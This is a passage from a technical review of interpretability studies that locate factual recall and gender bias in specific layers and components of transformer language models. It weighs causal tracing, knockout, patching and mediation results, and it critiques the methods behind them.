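Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to work out in detail how early MLP modules look up a fact. They studied how the 32-layer model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Their 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, and the model gave each athlete's sport a probability above 50%. Names are a useful test because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player, so the model has to combine them.

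The Google DeepMind team found that attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token. MLP modules in layers 2–6 then combine these into a single representation of the person, from which a linear classifier can identify the person's sport. An attention head in layer 16 extracts the sport for use at the end of the prompt.

They tested this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. A classifier built from the weights of the layer-16 head replaced everything that followed and still named the right sport for 98% of the athletes. The team then also removed the words before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy was 85% when they stopped at layer 6 and 94% when they included more MLP modules, compared with about 33% for guessing among three sports. Accuracy rose gradually with each added layer, so the team says it could have ended the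 lookup almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. Recall therefore doesn't finish at layer 6, which is a convenient boundary.

For this type of fact, the experiments suggest that the early layers add the sport to the representation of a name, as well as a clearer identity. The sport can be read from the vector at the last name token even when the input is only the name, so the model apparently retrieves it whether or not the prompt requires it.

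How the five MLP modules do this remained unclear. The Google DeepMind team tested whether individual neurons each detect a complete name and output all the facts the model has stored about that person. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, which is evidence against this hypothesis. Cutting the links between the MLP modules reduced performance, so the modules build on one another's output.

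Another hypothesis was that the first modules convert each name into an arbitrary code, unrelated to the codes of similar names, and later modules look the code up. In its strict form, this predicts that a probe for the sport will do no better than chance in the early layers and then improve abruptly. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The team thinks a looser version of the hypothesis could be partly right but found it very hard to test.

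They did find one neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average raised the model's loss (prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". The team judged that it had mostly failed to explain the computation, which was its more ambitious aim. Its experiments locate the lookup of one kind of fact in a range of layers but give little support for locating a fact in particular neurons.

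### Separate vectors for subject, relation and object

*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) compares recall to a mathematical function, with the subject as input, the relation as the operation and the object as the result. Wang and Xu used 26 types of fact to look for vectors corresponding to each part in Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, which have 32 layers each. They applied causal tracing with noise on the subject, the relation or both.

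| Part of the fact | Tokens where restoration worked | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The subject's own tokens | 0–14 |
| Relation | The relation's own tokens | 0–10 |
| Object | The final token | 15–31 |

The pattern fits the three-step account, including that information about the relation leaves its position earlier than information about the subject. It also held when Wang and Xu reversed the order of subject and relation in the prompt. They then swapped these vectors between prompts about different subjects or relations to test whether the answer would change to match the swapped part. They concluded that the vectors act as separate components.

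However, as in other causal tracing, the layer ranges depend partly on the layers at which attention moves information between tokens. The boundary near layer 15 shows roughly where this happens, but it doesn't show which layers' weights store the fact.

### Patching between right and wrong answers

Some attempts to find a decisive layer have failed. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) compared how models process right and wrong answers to the same 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport. One question asks whether a patient on warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. Marín added either the right or the wrong answer to the prompt and trained probes to tell the two versions apart. In six models, probe accuracy peaked at 74–85%, compared with 50% for guessing, between a fifth and a half of the way up the layers.

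Marín then copied the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's score returned, with 1 meaning full recovery. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average was about zero at every depth. In Mistral 7B, it reached 0.32 on questions that require a specialist rule, but with a standard deviation of 0.96. Marín concludes that the test found no single responsible layer in these two models. The test can't distinguish between a mechanism spread over many layers and a local one that the method missed.

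The method described in the paper gives a reason to doubt even this limited result. According to the paper, each answer is a single token at the end of the prompt, so all the earlier tokens are the same in both runs. Their vectors are the same too, because attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones. Copying the vector at the answer token should therefore reproduce the right-answer run exactly, at any layer, and give a recovery of 1. Marín excluded a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, as faulty because it showed full recovery at every layer, including the first. But the method as described should produce that result, although average recoveries as high as 1.38 do suggest some fault.

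The paper's sample answers are whole sentences. If the experiment used those, a patch at one token would have left the rest of the wrong answer in place, so low recovery in the early layers would be expected. The null result is weak evidence against localised recall until someone repeats the test with a checked procedure.

### Unused signals and self-repair

Properties that can be decoded from a vector may play no part in the model's answer. In Geva and colleagues' 2023 experiments, for example, the attributes rate at the last subject token kept rising through the final layers, too late for attention to carry much to the end of the prompt. The Google DeepMind team addressed this problem by changing only the part of the vector that its probe reads. The change affected the model's output, which suggests that later layers use that part.

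Blocking, by contrast, can miss a component that the model uses. One cause is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed component. Suppose that one attention head adds 3 points to the score of "Seattle" and a later head adds 1 (invented numbers). The later head's input includes what the first head wrote to the residual stream, so blocking the first head changes that input, and the later head might now add 3 points. The total would then fall only from 4 to 3, and the first head would seem to contribute 1 point when it normally contributes 3. The Google DeepMind team cites self-repair as a reason for caution about its own results from removing single neurons.

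One way to avoid this is to measure a component's direct effect. In the work on athletes, the Google DeepMind team replaced a head's output with its output for an athlete in another sport, but only along the path directly to the final decoding step. The layers in between still received the original output, so they had nothing to compensate for. This measures what the head adds to the score directly, but not what it contributes through later layers.

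A small drop can also occur without any compensation. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that factual recall combines several independent mechanisms, each of which adds to the score of the right answer. Removing one leaves the others working, so the right answer may still score highest. An experiment that counts only correct answers would then record no effect, even if the answer's probability had fallen considerably.

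Information may also have moved between positions before the blocked layer. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the relation in just one layer of GPT-2 XL, the probability of the predicted answer hardly changed, although blocking wider windows of layers had shown that the prediction depends on it. They blocked several layers at once to reduce the chance that information would get around the block.

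## Whether the factual result holds in other models and for other prompts

Most of the experiments described so far used GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), and prompts that the model had completed correctly. The finding that early and middle MLP modules recall facts might hold only for those models or prompts. Researchers have since repeated the tests on other model families and sorted prompts by how the model probably arrived at its answer.

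### Seventeen models and three tests

Choe and colleagues tested 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters from four groups: OpenAI's GPT-2 together with GPT-J, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which are Llama or Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own larger model. For each model, the team used 100 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, and examined the last token of the subject.

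The restoration test followed the original causal tracing procedure. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, early MLP modules had strong effects, as expected. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, the strongest effects came from early attention modules, concentrated around the fourth of 28 layers.

In the severing test, the team froze each type of module at its corrupted output in the layers where its effects were most concentrated. The table gives the share of the restoration effect that disappeared.

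| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the Qwen models depend on MLP modules about as much as Llama does, and hardly at all on attention.

In the third test, a knockout, Choe and colleagues set the output of one type of module to zero at the last subject token, in five consecutive layers, and measured the change in the attributes rate. Unlike Geva and colleagues (2023), they also counted near-synonyms if a separate language model rated their similarity at 0.7 or more. By this rule, "computer" matches "laptop" (0.71), but "movie" does not match "cinema" (0.68). Blocking early MLP modules lowered the rate substantially in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, blocking early attention modules also lowered it substantially.

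Two of the three tests therefore point to early attention in Qwen, but the severing test does not. Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the severing test, arguing that information can get around a blocked attention module by other paths but not around a blocked MLP module. They trust the knockout test more, and conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual associations in early attention modules.

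The design of the severing test suggests another reason. It restores a clean vector only at the last subject token, so the earlier tokens of the name still carry noise. With "Space Needle", attention at the end of "Needle" draws on "Space", which is still corrupted. It therefore gathers mostly corrupted information, and freezing it changes little even if it contributes a lot in a normal run. The MLP module at "Needle" takes its input from the clean vector, so freezing it interrupts a computation that was working. Restoring attention's own output gives the model everything that attention gathered from "Space" in the run without noise. If early attention in Qwen collects the parts of a name, this would explain why it had a large effect under restoration and a small one under severing.

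### Storing facts or assembling names

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) had already found the same pattern in GPT-J. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, they traced 501 facts and found strong effects for the earliest attention modules at the last subject token, which GPT-2 XL had not shown. Severing attention left the results almost unchanged, but severing the MLP modules removed much of the effect, up to about layer 8. They suggested that early attention was probably recognising and grouping the pieces of the subject's name, and that MLP modules in layers 3–8 then supplied the memorised properties. Choe and colleagues list GPT-2 Large, rather than GPT-J, as the exception in the GPT group, so the two studies don't fully agree on GPT-J. The Qwen pattern may be less unusual than a division into families implies.

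Choe and colleagues tested a version of this explanation, in which early attention only joins the pieces of a name. If that were so, its effect should vanish when the name is a single token. They built 100 prompts with one-token subjects, reworded so that all the models gave the same predictions, and repeated the restoration test. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT models. They conclude that the reliance on attention is intrinsic to Qwen.

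This is good evidence that early attention does more than join tokens, but weaker evidence that attention stores facts. When a one-token subject opens the prompt, attention at that position can use only the subject's own vector and any marker that the model places before the text, so its output is largely a transformed copy of the subject's vector. Restoring that output could therefore produce the same result whether attention supplied the fact itself or only identified the subject, with MLP modules in later layers looking up the fact.

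The knockout is ambiguous too, because the attributes rate also falls when a model merely fails to identify the subject. All three tests fit an account in which early attention helps to identify the subject and MLP modules then do much of the recall. The 84% drop from severing MLP modules in Qwen is hard to explain if attention alone holds the facts. Editing the attention weights would be a more direct test. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that edits to attention modules worked considerably worse than edits to MLP modules. Choe and colleagues recommend that people editing Qwen models target attention, but they did not try such edits.

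Results also vary more within each family than the four models in the table suggest. GPT-2 Large showed early attention effects that the smaller and larger GPT-2 models did not. In Llama-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear role for attention, but blocking early attention in the knockout test caused a clear drop. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent knockout results. For the Qwen family as a whole, Choe and colleagues describe attention and MLP modules as working jointly in the early layers, which is a more cautious claim than their main conclusion.

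They looked for a design feature that would explain the difference and found none. The number of neurons in each MLP module doesn't separate the groups, since Qwen2.5-1.5B has 8,960, between Llama-3.2-1B's 8,192 and Llama-3.1-8B's 14,336. The total number of attention heads doesn't either, since the two Qwen sizes they compared have 336 and 1,920, on either side of GPT-2 XL's 1,200. Llama and Qwen also use the same variant of attention and have vocabularies of similar size. The distilled DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they came from, so the later training apparently didn't change where the effects appear. The remaining possible explanations are combinations of these features and differences in the original training.

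### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models, which fill in a row of masked tokens over several steps, are a stronger test of generality because their attention runs in both directions. In a GPT-type model, the last subject token is the first position that can attend to the whole name, which might explain its importance. In a diffusion model, every token of the name can attend to all the others and to the rest of the prompt.

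*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares two masked diffusion models with GPT-type models of the same size and depth. It pairs LLaDA with Llama-3-8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were the starting point for Dream's training. The team added eight masked tokens after each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, where MLP modules had the main effect. The special role of that token therefore doesn't depend on reading from left to right. It isn't universal, though, since the effect in a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, peaked at the first subject token.

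The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, than in Llama and Qwen. Among the third of facts that each model predicted most confidently, restoration at the early site recovered at most 86% of the lost probability in Llama compared with 31% in LLaDA, and 77% in Qwen compared with 53% in Dream. Differences in confidence don't explain this, because among facts with similar clean probabilities, LLaDA's peak was still 18–57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's.

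The team concludes that diffusion models recall facts in the same place but spread recall over more layers and positions. Part of this difference might come from the procedure. Tokens after the subject pick up noise from it, and in a diffusion model, unlike a GPT-type model, they can pass that noise back to the restored position in the next layer. Two other methods support the finding about location. In both diffusion models, setting MLP outputs to zero and computing gradient scores ranked the layers much as tracing did, with rank correlations of at least 0.90.

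In Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, early attention had a noticeable effect, but it was smaller than that of the early MLP modules. Choe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, and both studies found that early attention matters in the Qwen family. They differ mainly on how much it matters.

### Searching for layers that respond to facts

In September 2026, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, located factual layers for a practical purpose: they wanted a signal that warns when a model is about to state something false. They set the outputs of all MLP modules in a seven-layer window to zero and measured the loss in the answer's log-probability:

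Δ(w) = log P(answer, intact model) − log P(answer, window w removed)

They moved the window up four layers at a time and used trivia questions that the model could already answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, but the score was highest for layers 12–18 in Llama and layers 20–26 in Mistral. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the score was highest for layers 12–18, but the effect was more diffuse.

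These windows are higher than the early sites in the tracing studies, but the search could not have found an early site because Ryu and colleagues began at layer 8. They took the layers below it to handle general linguistic structure. Of the critical layers in GPT-J, 3–8, only layer 8 would have been within their range. They also did not confine the knockout to the subject's tokens, so the peak may include work that MLP modules do at the end of the prompt. The result shows which of the middle and upper windows matters most for producing an answer, but not whether earlier layers matter more.

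Removing the chosen window made answers, names and numbers much less likely but hardly affected function words such as "the". Any damaging change to the model would probably produce some of this contrast, because function words are often predictable from grammar alone. Ryu and colleagues also found that false statements depended on these layers. When a model made up an answer, the invented words produced abnormally large scores more often than the other words did. The window therefore seems to help produce specific content, whether or not that content is true.

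Removing MLP modules affected answers more than removing attention modules (a score of 9.6 compared with 3.9), which agrees with most of the tracing results. Removing both gave 8.4, less than removing the MLP modules alone. If the score measured how much factual information each module supplies, removing more modules should not lower it, so some of the damage must come from the mismatch between the remaining modules and the removed ones.

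All the models in these comparisons are fairly small by current standards. The largest model Choe and colleagues traced has 14 billion parameters, and the 2026 studies mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion.

### Right answers reached in different ways

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" correctly because it learned where the author was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that the earlier studies counted every correct answer as recall. They examined the 1,209 facts behind the original tracing conclusions for GPT-2 XL. The model probably relied on a shortcut for 510 of these, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the facts.

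They built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and for Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, sorting predictions into four kinds:

- Exact recall: the model gives the right answer about a well-known subject, the answer is among its top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the prompt, and no shortcut would produce it. Page views on Wikipedia stand in for how well known the subject is.
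- Heuristics: the prompt concerns an invented person, so there is nothing to remember, but the model makes a consistent prediction that fits a known bias, such as giving South Korean citizenship to someone with a Korean-sounding name.
- Guesswork: the prediction is of the right type, such as a city, but changes when the wording does.
- Generic text: the prompt comes from an ordinary Wikipedia sentence whose next word isn't a name or number.

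In causal tracing, only exact recall produced a clear peak at MLP modules in the middle layers at the last subject token. For generic text and guesswork, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. For heuristics, no position stood out.

Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 cases of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average map again showed a peak in the middle layers, although 67% of the prompts in the mixture did not support it. They had already divided each effect by the probability lost to noise, so a difference in scale between prompts does not by itself explain why the exact recall cases dominate. They suggest that these cases may still dominate because the model is more confident in those answers. An average over correct answers can therefore show a clear location even when it applies to only a minority of them.

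They also repeated Geva and colleagues' attention-blocking experiment on GPT-2 XL. The table shows roughly how much the prediction's probability falls when the last token can't attend to the subject, or to the rest of the prompt.

| Kind of prediction | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |
| Heuristics | little or none | 20% |

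The original drops, up to 60% for the subject and 35–45% for the other tokens, are between those for exact recall and those for guesswork, as we would expect if the original prompts contained both. For genuine recall, the path from the subject matters more than the original average suggested, and the path from the relation may matter less.

This supports the account of recall in the middle layers but limits how often it applies. The sorting is imperfect because the sets differ in more than the model's method, since exact recall involves famous subjects and heuristics involve invented people. The 1,000 exact-recall prompts that Saynova and colleagues traced in GPT-2 XL came from at most 191 different facts, many of them in several wordings, so they are not 1,000 independent tests. They also found that results within each kind still depended on the probability of the prediction. Even so, a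 small classifier using only the tracing results could identify which of the four kinds a prediction was with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% for random choice.

### Repeated passages and memorised labels

Models also memorise passages that they can repeat word for word. If repeated text depended on different layers from facts, the middle-layer result would be specific to factual recall. The evidence is thin. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) reviews two relevant studies. Stoehr and others examined 50-token passages that the 12-layer GPT-Neo-125M had memorised, and found the lower layers most relevant. Haviv and others found that BERT and GPT-2 retrieve both idioms and facts in early layers, while later layers raise the model's confidence. The second study gives little reason to think that memorised text and facts depend on different layers. The first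 is hard to compare with results from GPT-2 XL, which has four times as many layers as GPT-Neo-125M.

Dankers and Titov studied how models memorise something more arbitrary, wrong labels. They trained four 12-layer models, including BERT and GPT-Neo-125M, on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews or detecting hate speech. In each task, they gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label. A model can learn these labels only by memorising them, since they contradict the pattern in the other examples.

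The researchers trained a twin of each model on the correct labels, then swapped layers between the two to find which ones held the memorised labels. Replacing such a layer with the twin's should make the model lose those labels. They checked the method by forcing the wrong labels into two chosen layers, and layer swapping almost always identified those layers. Gradient scores and probes did worse, ranking a correct layer first only slightly more than 60% of the time. Studies of facts in pretrained models can't check their methods this way, because the facts' true location isn't known.

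In models free to use every layer, memorisation was spread across layers. For most combinations of model and task, replacing any single layer removed less than 15% of the memorised labels, on a scale where replacing all 12 layers counts as 100%. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in detail, removing all the memorised labels required replacing 7 to 10 layers. Which layers mattered most depended on the task. Early layers mattered most for judging whether one sentence followed from another, while the very first layers and some middle layers mattered most for film reviews. Deeper layers generally mattered more for tasks on which the model performed better with new examples.

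This result shows that a small transformer can memorise something reliably without any one layer being responsible for it, and that the layers involved can change with the task even when the architecture stays the same. It doesn't show that facts are equally dispersed, because a wrong label learned late in training differs from a fact that recurs throughout a model's training data.

The table below compares the locations these studies report. It includes relative depth where a study gives layer numbers, counting the lowest layer as 1. On this scale, the MLP peak in the original tracing of GPT-2 XL is at 38%.

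| Model | Method | Module | Relative depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Severing | MLP | 14–32% | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Restoration, severing, knockout | MLP | Early layers | Choe and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Restoration | Attention | About 14–18% | Choe and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Severing | MLP | Early layers | Choe and colleagues |
| LLaDA, Dream | Restoration, knockout | MLP | Early to middle layers | *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* |
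| GPT-2 XL, exact recall only | Restoration | MLP | Middle layers | Saynova and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knockout from layer 8 upwards | MLP | 41–59% | Ryu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | Knockout from layer 8 upwards | MLP | 66–84% | Ryu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knockout from layer 8 upwards | MLP | 46–68%, diffuse | Ryu and colleagues |
| Four 12-layer models, wrong labels | Layer swapping | Whole layers | Spread out, varies by task | Dankers and Titov |

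## Interventions that look for social bias in particular layers

Researchers first applied mediation analysis to language models to study gender bias, two years before Meng and colleagues adapted it to facts. Vig and colleagues explain the method with the example of a drug trial. The drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on health from its indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a change to the prompt takes the place of the drug, and a component of the network that of the aspirin.

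### Replacing "nurse" with "man"

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence openings, such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse cried because", with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts. For each one they computed the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities, y, always with the pronoun that goes against the stereotype on top. They then swapped the profession for "man", or for "woman" in the case of professions such as "doctor", and defined two effects:

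TE = y(swapped prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

IE = y(original prompt, one component set to its value in the swapped prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

For "The nurse said that", the total effect (TE) is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. As an invented example, if setting one component to its "man" value doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, that component's indirect effect (IE) would be 1.

The total effect reflects the meaning of "man" as well as any stereotype about the profession. "Man" makes "he" likely by definition, so a model with no stereotype about nurses, whose ratio for "nurse" was exactly 1, would still have a total effect of about 12. The components with large indirect effects are those that can carry the gender of "man" to the prediction, and they may or may not be the ones that produce "she" after "nurse". Some evidence suggests that the total effect also tracks stereotypes. Across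 the GPT-2 models, its logarithm correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with crowdworkers' ratings of how gendered each profession is. In a version of GPT-2 small with random weights, the average total effect was 0.12, compared with 112 in the trained model.

### Effects at the profession word

Vig and colleagues use "neuron" for a single number in the residual-stream vector, while most other work described here uses it for a value inside an MLP module. They changed these numbers only at the profession word. In the GPT-2 models, the effects were strongest in the word embedding and the first layer, with a small rise in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, changing 4% of the neurons together had as much effect as changing all of them, and 57% of those neurons came from the embedding and the first layer.

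Some of this early concentration follows from the design of the experiment. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so it must produce the total effect. A change in an upper layer can reach the end of the prompt only through the few attention modules above it. We would therefore expect the effect to decline with depth for almost any property of a word. But the design does not determine how few neurons are needed.

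The early peak also depends on the model and on the pronoun. Vig and colleagues tested five models outside the GPT-2 family, including BERT and XLNet, and none had the same sharp drop after the embedding. Most had a rough, gradual decline, and in Transformer-XL the effects rose through the first third of the layers. When they replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects in GPT-2 medium were spread much more evenly over the layers.

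Changing single neurons had very little effect. In GPT-2 small, their separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but some of it may come from measuring effects with a ratio. Suppose ten neurons each double the ratio, whatever the others do. Each has an indirect effect of 1, so the separate effects add up to 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024 and have an effect of 1,023. Vig and colleagues report that their results are robust to other measures, including differences in probability, so the ratio may not account for the whole gap.

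### Attention heads that link a pronoun to a person

For attention heads, the team used a different task, based on the Winobias dataset. One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model is likely to continue with "was caring" if it takes "she" to be the nurse, and with "was screaming" if it takes "she" to be the farmer. They changed "she" to "he", recorded each head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words, and substituted those weights into the run with "she".

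Changing just 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. The most influential heads attended to different words. In one example, a head in layer 5 attended to the person who fits the stereotype, another in the same layer to the words after that person, and a head in layer 4 to the other person. Larger GPT-2 models also had their most influential heads in the middle layers.

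The heads' separate effects added up to roughly their joint effect, differing by at most 11.3%. Vig and colleagues infer that heads, unlike neurons, work independently. But the contrast may be partly due to arithmetic. The total effect in this task is only 0.25 for GPT-2 small, and when ratios change this little, multiplying the changes gives almost the same result as adding them. If their effects multiplied, ten heads that each raised the ratio by 2% would together raise it by 22%, close to the sum of 20%.

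For their main results, Vig and colleagues also removed the prompts with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small. With all 160, the total effect falls from 0.25 to about 0.12. The middle-layer heads therefore explain the model's behavior on the prompts where it follows the stereotype most clearly.

### Attention heads that bring gender to the last word

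Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for heads in the same model but used the profession prompts. They reason that the last word of "The nurse said that" contains no information about gender, so attention heads must bring it there from "nurse". They replaced the outputs of heads at the last word with outputs from the "man" or "woman" version of the prompt, and chose the important heads in three ways:

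- Mediation analysis tests each head separately and keeps the ten with the largest indirect effects. It is simple, but it can miss heads that matter only in combination.
- Automated circuit discovery tests the connections between components and removes each one that makes no difference to the gap between the two pronouns. The remaining network is called a circuit.
- DiffMask+, the team's own method, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every head at once. Training rewards a large change in the predicted pronoun and penalises using many heads or disturbing the model's other predictions.

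Five heads appeared in all three selections. Most of the selected heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues found theirs in layers 4 and 5. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets explain the difference, which seems plausible given what each task requires. In "The nurse said that", the next word is a pronoun, so a late head can affect the answer directly by copying gender to the last word of the prompt. The Winobias prompt already contains the pronoun, so the model has to work out whom it refers to and then predict what that person was doing. Linking the pronoun to the nurse near the top of the network would leave few layers for that prediction. The interventions also differ, because Vig and colleagues changed where the heads attended, while Chintam and colleagues changed what the heads wrote to the residual stream.

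Chintam and colleagues then tested whether training only the selected heads would reduce bias. They fine-tuned parts of the model on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table gives the average improvement over the original model on two tests of gender bias. CrowS-Pairs compares more and less stereotypical versions of varied sentences. The Winobias test here uses sentences whose grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to.

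| Part trained | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Ten random heads, none of them selected | −0.2% | 1.9% |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole model | −1.4% | 4.6% |

On CrowS-Pairs, the selected heads did better than anything else, although DiffMask+ only lowered the share of stereotypical choices from 58% to 55%. On Winobias, the selected heads did no better than random ones. The heads that carry gender to a pronoun in one kind of sentence are therefore not a general location for gender bias, even in this small model.

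### Tracing occupations with noise

In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied causal tracing to 1,000 sentences such as "The nurse is crying because" in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They measured bias as the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Noise lowered this difference by 0.229 on average in GPT-2 XL and by 0.354 in GPT-J.

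Restoring clean activations had strong effects in lower MLP modules at the last token of the occupation and in upper attention modules at the last word of the prompt. When Cai and colleagues held the MLP modules at their corrupted outputs, restoring the lower layers had little effect, but the effect of restoring the upper layers changed little. They propose that lower MLP modules add gender information to the occupation word and that upper attention modules then move it to the end of the prompt. Unlike the other model, GPT-2 XL also had a contribution from MLP modules around layer 35.

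These traces are harder to interpret than the traces of facts because Cai and colleagues added noise to every word of the prompt, including "is crying because", while Meng and colleagues added it only to the subject. Noise on every word also removes the information that a pronoun is likely to come next. Suppose that "she" has a probability of 0.40 and "he" 0.10, and that noise lowers both to a tenth of their values. The gap falls from 0.30 to 0.03, yet "she" is still four times as likely as "he". A component could therefore score highly by restoring the expectation of a pronoun, even if it carries no information about gender. This is more of a problem for the site at the end of the prompt than for the one at the occupation. Taking the absolute difference also hides cases in which a restored component reverses the preference.

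After the tracing, Cai and colleagues tried to make "he" and "she" equally likely after each of 299 occupations by editing the models' weights. They applied the edit to six MLP modules in the lower, middle or upper part of each model. The table shows the average gap between the two pronouns' probabilities on the profession prompts, in percentage points.

| Model | Unedited | Lower layers | Middle layers | Upper layers |
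|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama-7B | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama-13B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

Cai and colleagues interpret the better results from editing lower layers as confirmation of the tracing. However, they calculated every edit from the vector at the occupation word. In GPT-J, the upper edit covered layers 21–26 of 28, which leaves attention little opportunity to carry information from the occupation to the end of the prompt. An edit there would probably fail regardless of which layers had learned the association. Comparing the lower and middle layers is more informative, and in Llama-13B their results differ by less than one point.

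### Choosing between two people

*Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2025) studies forms of bias that don't depend on pronouns, using prompts that mention two people and include a question whose answer isn't in the text. In one prompt, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The bias ratio is the probability the model gives to the more likely person divided by the probability it gives to the other, so a ratio of 1 means no preference.

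Adiga and colleagues ranked the layers by how much attention the last token paid to the more likely person, averaged over the heads in each layer. The scores were highest around the last third of the layers, near layer 20 of 28 in GPT-J. The ranking is only an activation score, but they then tested it by intervening. In the three highest-ranked layers, they reduced the attention to the more likely person, trying several strengths for each prompt and keeping the one that brought the ratio closest to 1. In GPT-J, this reduced bias more than doing the same in three random, middle-ranked or bottom-ranked layers.

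A summary score averages exp(1 − b) over all prompts, where b is the bias ratio. A prompt on which the model shows no preference scores 1, and one with a ratio of 2 scores 0.37. For questions about age, the intervention raised GPT-J's score from 0.31 to 0.75. The score also rose for every other category of bias and for all the other models tested, including Llama 3.

The intervention shows that the choice depends on attention in these layers, but it is less clear whether it locates the bias. To name the grandfather, the model must take "grandfather" from the earlier text, so reducing attention to that word would make the answer less likely even if the text had stated outright that he was the uncomfortable one. Adiga and colleagues also ranked the layers by the difference in attention between the two people, which comes closer to measuring preference. Intervening on the layers chosen this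 way worked less well in all 11 categories of bias. This is consistent with the original layers retrieving whichever answer the model has already reached, and the stereotype entering elsewhere.

The search considered only attention at the last token, so it could not have found bias elsewhere. For example, it would have missed an MLP module in a lower layer that linked "grandfather" to discomfort with phones at an earlier token.

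### Different tokens and different answers

These studies locate social bias at points ranging from the word embedding to the last few layers, but they examined different tokens and gave the models different tasks.

| Study | Component changed | Token | Output | Strongest layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Numbers in the residual stream | Profession | "He" or "she" | Embedding and first layer in GPT-2 models |
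| Vig and colleagues | Attention weights | Final pronoun | One of two continuations | 4–5 of 12 |
| Chintam and colleagues | Head outputs | Last word | "He" or "she" | Mostly the last four of 12 |
| Cai and colleagues | MLP outputs | Occupation | Gap between "he" and "she" | Lower |
| Cai and colleagues | Attention outputs | Last word | Gap between "he" and "she" | Upper |
| Adiga and colleagues | Attention to the likelier person | Last token | One of two people | Around the last third |

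The results at the occupation word all point to early layers, while those at the end of the prompt point to middle or late layers. Information has to be present at "nurse" before attention can move it to "that", so measurements at only the last word will tend to identify later layers than measurements at only the occupation word. These results don't necessarily conflict, because gender bias may have more than one location.

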